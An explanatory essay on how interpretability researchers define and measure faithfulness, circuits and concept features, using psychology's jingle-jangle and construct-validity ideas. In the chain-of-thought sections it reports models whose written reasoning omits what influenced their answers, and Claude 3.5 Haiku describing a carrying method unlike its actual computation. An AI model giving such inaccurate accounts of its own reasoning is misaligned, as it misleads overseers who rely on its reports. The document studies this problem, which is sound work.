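# Inconsistent meanings of faithfulness, circuit and feature in interpretability research

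## How can one word hide several measurements?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Most of them now study language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the billions of internal numbers in such a network without anyone writing the rules it follows, so researchers study the result much as a biologist studies an organism. They publish explanations, often with scores meant to show how good those explanations are.

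Much of this literature relies on three terms. *Faithfulness* is, roughly, how well an explanation matches what the model actually does. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts that together carry out some behaviour. A *feature* is a unit of what the model takes in or represents. Researchers mostly share these rough definitions, but they turn them into procedures and numbers in very different ways. If two papers report a faithfulness score of 0.87, the scores may come from procedures with little in common. Psychologists ran into the same problem more than a century ago, and their vocabulary for it is useful here.

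### Two errors about names

Psychologists can't observe anxiety directly, so they infer it from sweating palms, ticks on a questionnaire or a friend's remark that someone seems tense. They call an attribute like this, which they postulate and can reach only through measurements, a *construct*. A procedure that turns it into a number, such as counting the ticks, is an *operationalisation*. One construct can have dozens of operationalisations, which may disagree even though they share its name.

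The *jingle error* is to assume that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. The *jangle error* is to assume that two measures capture different things because their names differ. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace the first idea to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Truman Kelley in 1927, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples of both from personality questionnaires. Their jingle example is two scales labelled "orderliness", one of which asks people whether they do unexpected things and the other whether they can never find anything. A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would get opposite results on the two. Their jangle example is the statement "I finish whatever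 I begin", which can be used to measure either "grit" or "conscientiousness".

Neither error is rare. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (2023) counts 15 different tests named "job satisfaction scale" and 11 named "self-efficacy scale" in a single database. Jingle is probably harder to catch. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that psychologists have concentrated on jangle because their standard statistics are good at exposing redundancy. Researchers can give both tests to the same people and see whether the scores rise and fall together. The same comparison would expose many jingle errors too, but researchers have no obvious reason to run it when the tests share a name.

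### Reliable is not the same as valid

*Reliability* is how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats it or applies it to other samples. The classical theory of tests writes an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus random error $E$, where the error averages out to zero over many repetitions. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from noise:

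$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Here Var stands for variance, the usual measure of how widely a set of numbers is spread.

*Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which applies this theory to the scoring of machine-written text, distinguishes random error from systematic error. Systematic error pushes scores in the same direction every time, so repeating the test can't reveal it. For example, measuring someone's head with a tape measure gives nearly the same number on Monday and Tuesday, but that consistency is no evidence that head size measures intelligence.

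Real tests fail more subtly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, mention an exam in interpreting data whose scores partly reflected reasoning skill and partly a habit of answering "probably true" where others would answer "certainly true". Because such a habit is steady across questions, it can make the test appear more consistent even though it has nothing to do with reasoning.

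Sometimes an outside standard can show whether a test measures what it is named for. For example, an employer who uses a block-sorting test to choose workers can wait and see who works well. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with cases where there is no standard that everyone accepts. Their answer, *construct validity*, treats a claim such as "this test measures anxiety proneness" as a small scientific theory whose consequences can be checked.

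In their invented example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Other results favor anxiety. The test correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Psychiatric patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest. The test has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although a test of ambition should correlate with both. The case for anxiety rests on all these results together, including the near-zero correlations.

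Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws behind such predictions a *nomological network*. It ties the construct to observations and to other constructs, and they argue that it gives the construct its meaning. Suppose one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others, while a second includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it doesn't. More data won't resolve this disagreement because they are testing different claims.

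A lower correlation than expected between two tests does not show whether the problem is in one of the tests or in the assumption that both measure a single construct. Cronbach and Meehl therefore ask for an estimate of how valid a test is, rather than a yes or no. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which creativity by definition excludes. Then at least $0.40^2$, or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle, a tentative lower bound on the relevant part is $0.60^2$, or 36 per cent. The relevant part would then be between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range but more useful than calling the test "validated".

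### Agreement, and the wrong sort of agreement

Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this outlook into two requirements. *Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of one construct agree, and *discriminant validity* is evidence that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. People tend to remember only the first, but a test can also fail by correlating too well with a measure of something that was supposed to be different.

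The standard example is a test of "social intelligence" that Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on remembering faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. Each correlated at least as strongly (0.31 to 0.48) with the part of an ordinary mental alertness test that used a similar kind of task. Campbell and Fiske saw no sign that the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

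Campbell and Fiske argue that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. A questionnaire score, for example, depends partly on how a person fills in questionnaires. Two questionnaires might therefore agree because they measure the same trait or because they share a method. Psychologists call agreement that comes from a shared method *method variance*. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. To separate trait from method, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and puts the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

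One of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, shows how poorly two measures of the same trait can agree. Classmates' ratings of courtesy had a respectable reliability of 0.82. But those ratings correlated 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, and only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. That last correlation is low partly because the word test's reliability was only 0.28. Noise in either measure caps the correlation at the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here about 0.48. But 0.13 is far below that cap, and the word test's courtesy score correlated slightly better with rated honesty (0.14) than with rated courtesy.

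The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a more drastic solution in 1927. He held that each distinct set of operations defines its own concept and, strictly speaking, needs its own name. A field that followed him would never commit a jingle error, but it would also have no grounds for saying that two procedures address the same question. Campbell and Fiske instead asked for some convergence between methods, short of perfect agreement.

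The same problems occur in machine learning. Xiao and colleagues reanalysed ratings that three experts gave to 1,700 machine-written summaries. Every set of ratings was highly consistent, at 0.91 or above. Two experts judging coherence agreed at 0.69 to 0.81, but a single expert's ratings of coherence and relevance, which are defined quite differently, correlated almost as closely, at 0.65 to 0.71. A further statistical analysis still favoured separate dimensions, so the experts didn't treat the two words as simple synonyms. An automatic scorer using GPT-4 did worse. It was told to judge coherence, but its scores correlated more closely with the experts' ratings of fluency (0.75) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65).

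### What researchers do to a model

Interpretability researchers work with a language model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes when it reads a text. Each layer computes long lists of these numbers from the numbers before it. Some of the parts that compute them, called *attention heads*, copy information from one position in the text to another. Given the letters "ABABA", for instance, certain heads find the earlier occurrences of "A", copy the "B" that followed each one, and so raise the model's score for "B" as the next letter.

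That account of the heads is an *explanation* of the model, which means it is simpler than the model and makes a claim about what the model's output depends on. Some other explanations mark the input words that mattered most, and others consist of the reasoning the model writes before its answer. All of them leave things out. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that a complete causal account of a complex system would be too burdensome to be useful. So someone has to decide which omissions are harmless, and faithfulness scores are largely meant to measure this.

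Psychologists have to infer a student's anxiety indirectly, but interpretability researchers can change any number inside a network and watch what happens. The most common intervention is *ablation*, which replaces part of the model's internal activity with something else. If the output stays about the same, that part presumably didn't matter much. The difficulty is deciding what to use as the replacement.

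Take a toy model whose score for "B" after "ABABA" is 8, of which one attention head supplies 6 and everything else supplies 2.

*Zero ablation* sets the head's contribution to 0. The score falls from 8 to 2, a loss of 6.

*Mean ablation* substitutes the head's average contribution over many texts. If that average is 2, the score falls to 4, a loss of 4.

*Resampling* replaces the head's activity with its activity on another text. On "ACACA", the head promotes "C" and pushes "B" down a little, contributing −1, so the score falls to 1 and the loss is 7.

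The head's measured importance is 6, 4 or 7, depending on the type of ablation, and none of these results is a mistake. Zero ablation measures what happens when the head supplies nothing, a state the model may never enter in normal use. Mean ablation keeps the head's typical signal and removes only what is particular to this text. Resampling replaces the head's signal with one from another text, pointing to a different answer, so the result depends on which text the researcher picked. In a real model, later parts would also react to the change, so the arithmetic would be less simple. Researchers can intervene at will, which gives them much better evidence than a questionnaire does, but it doesn't give them a single number that everyone must accept.

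Even the word "ablation" has two meanings. In machine learning generally, it usually means removing one part of a newly proposed method to see whether the method still performs well. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses the word in this sense.

### An old complaint

Lipton and Steinhardt's paper mostly lists bad habits in their own field, including in their own papers, and one of these is loose language. They borrow the term *suitcase word* from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who used it for words such as "consciousness" that pack together many meanings with no single origin. One of their examples is "interpretability", which has no agreed meaning, so papers that appear to answer one another may be about different concepts. Lipton and Steinhardt accept suitcase words in uses such as naming a university department "artificial intelligence", but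 object to them in technical arguments. "Generalisation", for example, can mean doing well on new examples of the same kind or doing well in the outside world, and a reader who confuses the two will overrate the system.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic" in the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. A broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The third use is social and covers research by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concerns about AI safety. The fourth covers all interpretability research, or at least all such research on language models. As an example of the odd results the social use produces, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide that classed a technique as mechanistic but not the paper it credited for that technique.

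They regard "mechanistic" as a special case because it marks membership of a group, and think that researchers usually settle ordinary disputes over terms by talking in shared venues. That may be too hopeful when the term names a score. A vague adjective in a title misleads readers about what sort of paper to expect, but a vague name for a score can lead people to rank methods by it, quote it beside other scores with the same name, and build on the winning method. Researchers could first borrow psychology's tests by applying the rival measures to the same explanations and checking whether they agree, and whether they agree more with each other than with measures of something else. This would help show whether two papers that report faithfulness have measured the same thing.

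## What do researchers mean by faithfulness?

Papers on quite different kinds of explanation tend to start from the same definition. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast faithfulness with *plausibility*, or how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation. If the program relied on something else, giving the judge that explanation may do more harm than giving none.

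People's approval of an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would show them when to trust the model, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Human judges can't provide correct explanations for comparison either, since anyone who already understood the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation.

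Researchers therefore test something observable and assume that it tracks the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature, without endorsing them:

- The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It justifies tests of whether an explanation, run as a small model of its own, reproduces the original model's decisions.
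- The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes a lot when the input and output barely change then counts as unfaithful.
- The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It justifies heat maps, which colour each word by its importance, and tests that delete the most important words.

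Any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, as most of the scores below do.

Faithfulness has a different meaning in text summarisation, where a summary is faithful if it accurately reflects its source document. A summary with a company's founding year as 1998 is unfaithful if the article gives 1989, regardless of how the model produced it.

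### Scores for parts of the input

Much of the early work on measuring faithfulness dealt with explanations that point to parts of the input. An *attribution* gives every word or other input feature an importance score, while a *rationale* selects some of them. To test either kind of explanation, researchers change the input and compare the model's new output with its old one.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and scores for testing rationales, proposed two measures that later papers use widely. Write $s(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on input $x$. Let $x^{R}$ be the input with only the rationale $R$ left in, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with the rationale taken out. Then

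$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The name "sufficiency" is a little confusing because a *lower* score is better. If the rationale is enough on its own, the model loses little confidence when given only the rationale. For comprehensiveness, a higher score is better, since deleting words the model relied on should reduce its confidence. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues first turn it into a rationale by taking its top-ranked words. They either take as many words as human annotators typically marked or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent.

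That conversion throws away the sizes of the attribution's numbers and keeps only their order. *Infidelity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the sizes as well. Let $\phi$ be the list of attribution scores and $I$ a change subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$ that the researcher chooses. Then

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\right)^2\right]$$

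The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in the model's score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. If each change only deletes words, the predicted drop is the sum of the deleted words' attribution scores. The formula squares the error and averages it over many changes, so lower is better.

Now take an input with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The model's score is 0.9 if *c* is present with at least one of *a* and *b*. It is 0.5 with *a* or *b* but no *c*, and 0.1 with *c* alone. On the full input the score is 0.9. Compare a rationale that consists only of *a* with one that consists only of *c*:

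| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Score without the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Rationale {a} does better on sufficiency, and {c} does better on comprehensiveness. Token *a* alone supports a fair amount of the prediction, but *b* can substitute for it, so deleting *a* doesn't lower the prediction. Token *c* contributes almost nothing alone, but the model can't reach 0.9 without it. Both sets of numbers are correct. The linearity assumption fails here because how much one token contributes depends on which others are present.

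Infidelity doesn't break the tie, because the same token can be rated most important or irrelevant, depending on $\mu$. If the researcher deletes one token at a time, deleting *a* or *b* has no effect and deleting *c* lowers the output by 0.4, so the perfect attribution is 0 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 0.4 for *c*. If the researcher deletes two tokens at a time, deleting *a* and *b* lowers the output by 0.8, and deleting either of them with *c* lowers it by 0.4. The perfect attribution is then 0.4 for *a*, 0.4 for *b* and 0 for *c*.

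Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known attribution methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the method that does so is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. For the removal of whole features one at a time, it is the method of blanking out each feature in turn. For a certain weighting over groups of features, it is Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the combinations it could join. Yeh and colleagues present this as a unifying result, and it is one, but it also means that the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

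### When two measures rank explanations differently

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two measures *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model score and input, the measures rank some pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. A tie on either measure doesn't count. The three-token example therefore proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

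Shanklin and colleagues prove the same for every pair of measures among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They compare three attributions for a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 on the full input. The first has a perfect infidelity of 0 but the worst sufficiency (19) and the worst comprehensiveness (14). The second has the best sufficiency (13) and a comprehensiveness of 15, while the third has a sufficiency of 14 and the best comprehensiveness (19). The conflict doesn't depend on features that lower the model's score, because switching on a feature never does so in this model.

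A single case is enough to prove rank non-equivalence, so the proof doesn't show how often conflicts occur in practice, but they do occur. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four attribution methods to a film-review classifier's verdict on "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to altered inputs, came last on sufficiency but first on a measure of how few of the top-ranked words one must delete to change the verdict. Another method, which deletes each word in turn and records the change, came first on sufficiency and last on the other measure.

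To locate such differences, Shanklin and colleagues write the measures in a common form, the *faithfulness functional*:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation. The distribution $\nu$ fixes which comparisons to make, and each comparison $\omega$ supplies an altered input $x'$. The rule $\ell$ assesses the model's response to that comparison. The rule $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the assessments into one number, usually by taking the mean. Either $\nu$ or $\ell$ must depend on the explanation, or the score wouldn't be about the explanation at all. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form, flipping signs where necessary so that higher is always better, and check that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of the eight show the range:

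| Measure | Altered input $x'$ | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale remains | $s(x') - s(x)$ | Mean (one comparison) |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale is gone | $s(x) - s(x')$ | Mean (one comparison) |
| Infidelity | The input minus a random change | Minus the squared error in the predicted drop | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | A baseline value replaces a random set of features | The actual drop, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
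| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise in the features outside the top-ranked set | Minus the absolute change in score | Mean |

For example, the table shows that infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare attribution scores with actual drops in the model's score. But if every attribution score is ten times too large, the correlation is still perfect, while infidelity is much worse.

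The form also makes it easier to see which interpretation of an explanation each measure assumes. A rationale could mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction". In the three-token case, the two interpretations favour different rationales, and Jacovi and Goldberg's definition doesn't specify which one to use. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness is incompletely specified.

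Their functional covers only tests that keep the model fixed and change its input. Researchers who study written reasoning or circuits often change something else.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reviews the tests researchers use on such text and on explanations that models write after answering. In one kind of test, the researcher edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For example, if a model has written that 1×2×3 is 6, the researcher changes the 6 to an 8 and lets the model finish. A model that still answers 6 has ignored its written reasoning and counts as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the reasoning often adds little to the model's accuracy, so a model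 that ignores the error may be answering from the question alone.

Another kind of test checks whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. The researcher adds a hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is A", and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. But a model can't be expected to mention an influence it doesn't detect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also cites work suggesting that a limited computing budget may cause the omission by leaving the written reasoning incomplete.

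One example shows how far the definitions diverge. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. Someone has added a false line to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model copies 32 into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning where the number came from.

For Barez and colleagues this is unfaithful, because the written steps are not the real reason for the answer. They define faithful reasoning as a correct *causal abstraction* of the model's computation. That is a simplified causal account that can leave out detail but must get the important causes right. They break this down into four requirements:

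- *Causal relevance*: changing a step to its opposite should affect the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer should come from the stated reasoning and not from a hidden motive.
- *Completeness*: the text should disclose every critical cause.
- *Soundness*: the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Barez and colleagues call the four requirements jointly necessary, but they don't strictly require soundness. They acknowledge that a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

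The test that edits the reasoning might lead to the opposite conclusion about the triangle example. If a researcher changed the final 32 to 40, the model might well answer 40, which would show that the answer depends on the written steps.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the reasoning. It uses "sufficiency" to mean that knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer, which is quite different from DeYoung and colleagues' formula. "Completeness" means that the prompt adds little information about the answer once the reasoning is known. "Necessity" means that perturbing the reasoning changes the answer. The triangle answer could pass all three tests, because the false number reached the answer through the written steps.

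In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) work out from the written reasoning which earlier steps are needed to justify each later one. They then measure how much the model's prediction of that later step also depends on the other earlier steps. If $D$ is all the information that earlier steps give about later steps and the answer, and $D_1$ is the part that comes from steps not needed for the justification, the unfaithful share is $D_1/D$. Both quantities are conditional on the prompt, so relying on a false line in the prompt doesn't itself count as unfaithful.

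Finally, *FACT-E* (2026) defines "intra-chain faithfulness" by whether the steps depend on one another logically and have correct content. The triangle reasoning fails that test because 5, 12 and 13 don't add up to 32. It would fail even if the model had actually made that mistake and accurately reported every step. A model that guessed an answer and then wrote a flawless proof could do well. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg warned against, since they wanted faithfulness tests to work equally well on wrong predictions and therefore not to rely on what the model should have done.

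### Circuits and concept directions

To test whether a circuit is faithful, researchers keep the input the same, ablate everything in the model outside the circuit, and compare what remains with the full model on a task. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual knowledge about gender in language models, takes its definition from the search method in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Under this definition, a circuit is faithful if ablating all the connections outside it doesn't change the model's behaviour on the task. In practice, the study looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80 per cent of the original performance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also allows a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and calls a circuit "$\varepsilon$-faithful" if the pruned model does nearly as well as the full one across a family of prompts.

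Faithfulness for a circuit resembles sufficiency for a rationale, since both compare the result from a part alone with the result from the whole. But a rationale is part of the text, while a circuit is part of the network, so a circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly without showing which words in the prompt mattered.

Other researchers explain a model through *concept directions*, patterns in its activations that correspond to an idea such as "positive sentiment". They usually test faithfulness by removing or strengthening the pattern and comparing the outputs before and after, so a faithful concept is one the model uses. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) scores faithfulness separately from readability, which it approximates by the coherence of the texts that most strongly activate a concept. The separation matters because a pattern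 can strongly affect the output without matching any idea a person would recognise.

### Matching the output and matching the process

Most of these tests compare outputs, but Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the process that produces them. The model assumption connects the two, but it is false for ordinary computer programs. For example, Olah (2025) notes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps. Olah uses *mechanistic faithfulness* for the stricter requirement that an explanation work by the same mechanism as the model.

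The requirement is especially important when researchers study a substitute for the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers build a "replacement model" in which a more interpretable component, a *cross-layer transcoder*, stands in for some of the original layers. They train the transcoder to approximate what those layers compute and then trace the steps inside the replacement. Those steps can differ from the original model's even when the outputs closely agree. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy model whose workings are known. The toy model computes its answer through a chain of steps, but the transcoder can represent it as a sum of direct, one-step routes. The resulting explanation matches the toy model's behaviour but misdescribes how it computes its answer. This result doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in large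 models.

Even when a circuit consists of the original model's own parts, a high score shows that those parts can support the behaviour on average, but not that they are specific to the task. In *GKnow*, for example, a circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher on a pronoun-based task than the circuit found for that task.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that output-based tests of written explanations measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model could produce an answer and a matching explanation through separate internal processes. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares each input token's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. They regard this as a step closer to the model's workings, but still classify it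 as a measure of self-consistency.

Researchers can sometimes directly detect a mismatch between a model's explanation and its internal computation. Barez and colleagues discuss an earlier study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a stored pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60 with features that calculate the sum. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method gives the same correct answer, so checking the output would not have revealed the mismatch.

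A vaguer answer would have been accurate, since Claude 3.5 Haiku does add the two numbers. Parcalabescu and Frank do not specify how much the internal processes that produce an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

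## Do faithfulness scores for input attributions agree?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, were the first to apply psychologists' reliability tests to faithfulness scores on a real model. They studied *saliency maps*, attributions that give each pixel of an image a relevance score. Nobody has the correct map for any image, so they couldn't directly check whether the faithfulness scores were valid. They checked consistency instead, because a faithfulness score that gives inconsistent results can't be valid.

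They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. For each of 10,000 test images they made maps with four saliency methods:

- *Sensitivity analysis* uses the size of the gradient at each pixel.
- *Gradient × input* multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.
- *Deep Taylor decomposition* passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the pixels.
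- *SHAP* approximates Shapley values.

They also ran an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the classifier. Its map would be the same for any classifier, so it could be faithful to this one only by chance.

Two of the faithfulness scores they tested delete pixels step by step, either most relevant first or least relevant first. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the classifier's confidence in its original answer after $k$ deletions, the score after $L$ steps is

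$$\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right] \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over images. A high score is good if the most relevant pixels go first, and a low score is good if the least relevant go first. The third score, which its inventors simply called "faithfulness", changes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's relevance with the resulting fall in confidence. "Deleting" a pixel meant painting it either the average colour of the dataset or a random colour.

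### Images as raters

In psychology, several raters may give one person the same set of tests. Tomsett and colleagues treated the classifier as the person, the saliency methods as the tests and the images as the raters. The faithfulness score is then the marking scheme. If the scheme is reliable, every image should rank the saliency methods in about the same order. *Krippendorff's alpha* measures how nearly they do:

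$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they agree no more than random rankings would, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest alpha was 0.48, for most-relevant-first deletion with the average colour. Even then, the rankings from different images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. Including the edge detector raised the alpha because it ranked low so consistently, and without it the value was 0.37. The "faithfulness" score had an alpha of only 0.04 under the same conditions. Someone who picks the saliency method with the best average score therefore can't be very confident that it will give the best map for the next image.

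Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether different scores picked out the same images as well explained. They correlated the scores across images, separately for each saliency method and the edge detector:

| Pair of scores | Lowest and highest correlation |
|---|---|
| "Faithfulness" and most-relevant-first deletion | 0.00 and 0.34 |
| "Faithfulness" and least-relevant-first deletion | −0.22 and −0.09 |
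| Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first deletion | 0.11 and 0.77 |
| Most-relevant-first deletion with average and with random colours | 0.57 and 0.77 |

Under least-relevant-first deletion, a lower score is better. If these correlations use the raw scores, the negative values therefore indicate weak agreement, and the positive values between the two deletion orders indicate disagreement. Fragile images could produce those positive values, since the classifier would lose confidence in them quickly whichever pixels were deleted first. Whether or not the correlations use raw scores, "faithfulness" is too weakly related to the deletion scores to substitute for them. Some of that weakness may be noise, because Tomsett and colleagues estimated faithfulness from only 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. But even a single deletion score correlated only moderately with itself when the deleted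 pixels were filled in differently.

### Why the two deletion orders disagreed

The methods' average rankings also conflicted. When deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient × input ranked highest under most-relevant-first deletion and lowest under least-relevant-first deletion, where the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes.

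Painting over pixels doesn't always remove information. Edge maps and deep Taylor maps give low relevance to large areas of even colour. Least-relevant-first deletion starts with those areas, and painting them the average colour barely lowers the classifier's confidence, so the maps score well. Most-relevant-first deletion starts with the edges, but an edge painted in one colour is still visible, only with a different contrast, so the classifier's confidence stays high and the maps score badly. The maps scored better with random colours, which break up the edge.

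The other cause is negative relevance. Gradient × input and SHAP can mark a pixel as evidence against the classifier's answer, and least-relevant-first deletion starts with the most negative pixels, not those nearest zero. Deleting evidence against an answer should raise confidence in it, but the classifier was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so its confidence in those could barely rise. Both methods did worse than random deletion overall, but better on the 1,600 images where confidence was 80 per cent or less.

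Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one task, and presented these results as an illustration of what can go wrong. Later writers sometimes leave out that limit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to attribution methods, cites Tomsett and colleagues for the claim that the method one score ranks highest is "often" ranked lowest by another. Its advice to use several scores and report their disagreements is still sensible.

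These scores can be reliable. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same psychological tests to scores that involve no deletion. They tiled four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from a target class, and measured what share of a map's positive relevance fell on those two. For the classifier ResNet50, alpha reached 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from 1,000 classes. For VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. Reliability depends on the model and the data as well as the score.

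Scoring saliency maps with mosaics also doesn't guarantee validity. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map with all its relevance on one pixel could get a perfect score and be useless. The several scores they built from the mosaics usually ranked the saliency methods differently.

### Can a score recognise a random explanation?

Chan and colleagues proposed a way to choose between conflicting scores. They define the *diagnosticity* of a score $F$ as the probability that it favours the more faithful of two explanations:

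$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$ according to $F$.

The difficulty is finding pairs whose true order is certain. Chan and colleagues took $u$ from a standard attribution method and made $v$ by giving each word a random number between 0 and 1. They generated 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, one built on BERT, an early language model, and one a simpler convolutional network. These are the average diagnosticities, in per cent:

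| Score | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity (correlation between importance and confidence as words are added) | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Share of words to delete before the verdict flips | 67.6 | 64.0 |
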